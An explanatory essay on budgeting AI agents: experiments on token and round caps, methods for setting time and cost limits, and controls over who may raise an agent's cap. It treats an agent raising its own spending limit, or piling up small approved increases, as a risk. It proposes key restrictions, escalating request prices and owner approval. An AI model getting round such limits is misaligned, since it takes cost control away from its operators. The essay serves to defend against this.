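A budget can also make the work worse without ever stopping a run. Ye and Tan tested this on 70 coding problems. One agent wrote the code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem once with a budget and once without:

| | With a budget | Without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 50,000 | None |
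| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Agents saw their budget and usage | Yes | No |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds used | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 37 (52.9%) | 42 (60.0%) |

The budgeted agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved five fewer problems. If budgets had no effect on success, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). That isn't strong evidence of a loss, but it doesn't show that success was equal. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 2 points better. A 16-point loss would be about a quarter of the problems the agents solved without a budget.

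To show that success was nearly equal, Ye and Tan would have had to choose the largest drop in success they could accept, such as 3 points, and test enough problems to rule out a larger one. The budget may be worthwhile even if it does lower success, because tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to 6,500.

The experiment also can't show where the savings came from, because the budgeted agents had a token cap, a limit on rounds, a limit of six model calls and information about their usage all at once. The 50,000-token cap probably never stopped a run, since token use varied so little between budgeted runs that none can have used more than about 30,000, so the savings probably came from the other three. The budgeted agents used about 2,000 tokens per round, compared with 11,500 for the agents without budgets. The usage information may have led to shorter answers, or the agents may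 have avoided the later rounds, which carry the longest histories. Separating these effects would require testing the changes one at a time.

In a smaller test, an agent wrote messages for 24 urgent crisis scenarios. With a limit on rounds and an explicit standard for a good enough message, it used 23% fewer tokens (p = 0.005). Quality did not differ significantly (p = 0.32), though again this doesn't prove it was equal. In one scenario, the agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. The clear standard may have helped as much as the limit, since the agent could use it to decide when to stop.

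Ye and Tan also compared three operating modes on 50 logic puzzles. Each mode set both the amount of reasoning and the time allowed:

| Mode | Reasoning | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

The paper presents this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but the time limits may explain most of the difference in quality. If timeouts were counted as failures, the urgent mode solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished, and the balanced mode solved 43 of 45. An operator who wants to save money could therefore try reducing the reasoning without shortening the time limit.

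### Choosing the figure

The best starting point for setting a limit is a record of what normal jobs use. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 65 of the 69 agent jobs in their own catalogue had a guessed limit of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds per attempt. Nobody had noticed that this was too short, because the software checked the limit only between attempts and the demonstration program took 0.4 seconds. When the researchers measured 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds and the slowest took 270.6. Enforcing the limit properly would have stopped every real run during its first attempt.

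They replaced the guesses with a formula:

time limit = maximum attempts × 90 seconds + wind-down reserve.

Three-quarters of the measured turns took 72.5 seconds or less. The researchers rounded this up to 90 seconds per attempt, so a job with ten attempts now gets 900 seconds plus the reserve. A slow turn can use time left over from faster ones, so the limit doesn't stop a quarter of jobs just because a quarter of turns take longer than 72.5 seconds. If the researchers had allowed 270 seconds per attempt, the attempt limit would almost always have stopped a run before the time limit did.

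For a system that reserves money before each call, the final cost of a job isn't quite enough. Chen and colleagues calculate the budget a past run would have needed as

needed budget = the highest value of (amount already spent + reservation for the next call).

A job that has spent 98 cents and reserves 9 cents for its last call needs a budget of $1.07, even if that call costs only 2 cents and the job's total comes to $1.00. This calculation uses only completed runs, because an interrupted run shows only part of what the job needed. A company that measures its jobs under a tight cap would underestimate what they need and set the next cap too low.

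The percentile at which the limit is set determines how often it interrupts normal jobs. Anthropic suggests starting at the 99th percentile for its advisory task budgets. At that level, a company with 1,000 normal jobs a day would interrupt about ten, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 50 minutes. The limit also has to be an amount the company can afford to lose, since a faulty run may use all of it. If normal jobs need more than that, splitting them into smaller jobs with a check in between is safer than raising the limit.

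AWS requires a project's spending limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of its likely spending, whichever is higher. This prevents ordinary variation in spending from stopping the project, but a customer running many servers has to stop some of them before setting a low limit.

### Who may raise it

The agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limit. At Anthropic, a request to the company's servers can raise a session's cap, so the agent must not hold a key that permits such requests. At AWS, anyone with access to a project can see its limit, but only the project's owners can change it. Jenkins's staff had to ask for approval when they reached their limits, but Jenkins had no limit and was near the top of the company's list of AI spenders. Requiring a second person's approval would be useful for executives too.

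Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to raise a session's cap. That program needs its own limit, because raising a $5 cap by $5 ten times allows $55 of spending. Increases approved by people can add up in the same way, particularly if each request looks small.

One way to discourage repeated requests is to make them more expensive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes this for agents that request extra permissions and pay for them from a budget. The price of a request is multiplied by

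1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age / T),

where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, λ sets the size of the increase, and T is the time after which an old request counts half as much. With λ at 0.5 and T at one hour, three requests in quick succession make the next one 2.5 times as expensive. After an hour without requests, the multiplier falls to 1.75. If the budget can't cover a request that is otherwise allowed, the decision goes to the agent's owner.

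A person deciding whether to raise a limit needs to know what the agent has finished, what is half done and what the rest might cost. Operators should also plan for what happens if nobody responds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a rollback when a deferred decision expires. For the billing move, the deadline should be before the next bills go out.

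The situation may also have changed by the time work resumes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. A long pause carries a similar risk. Staff may already have closed the 167th customer's old account, so the agent should check both systems before it continues.
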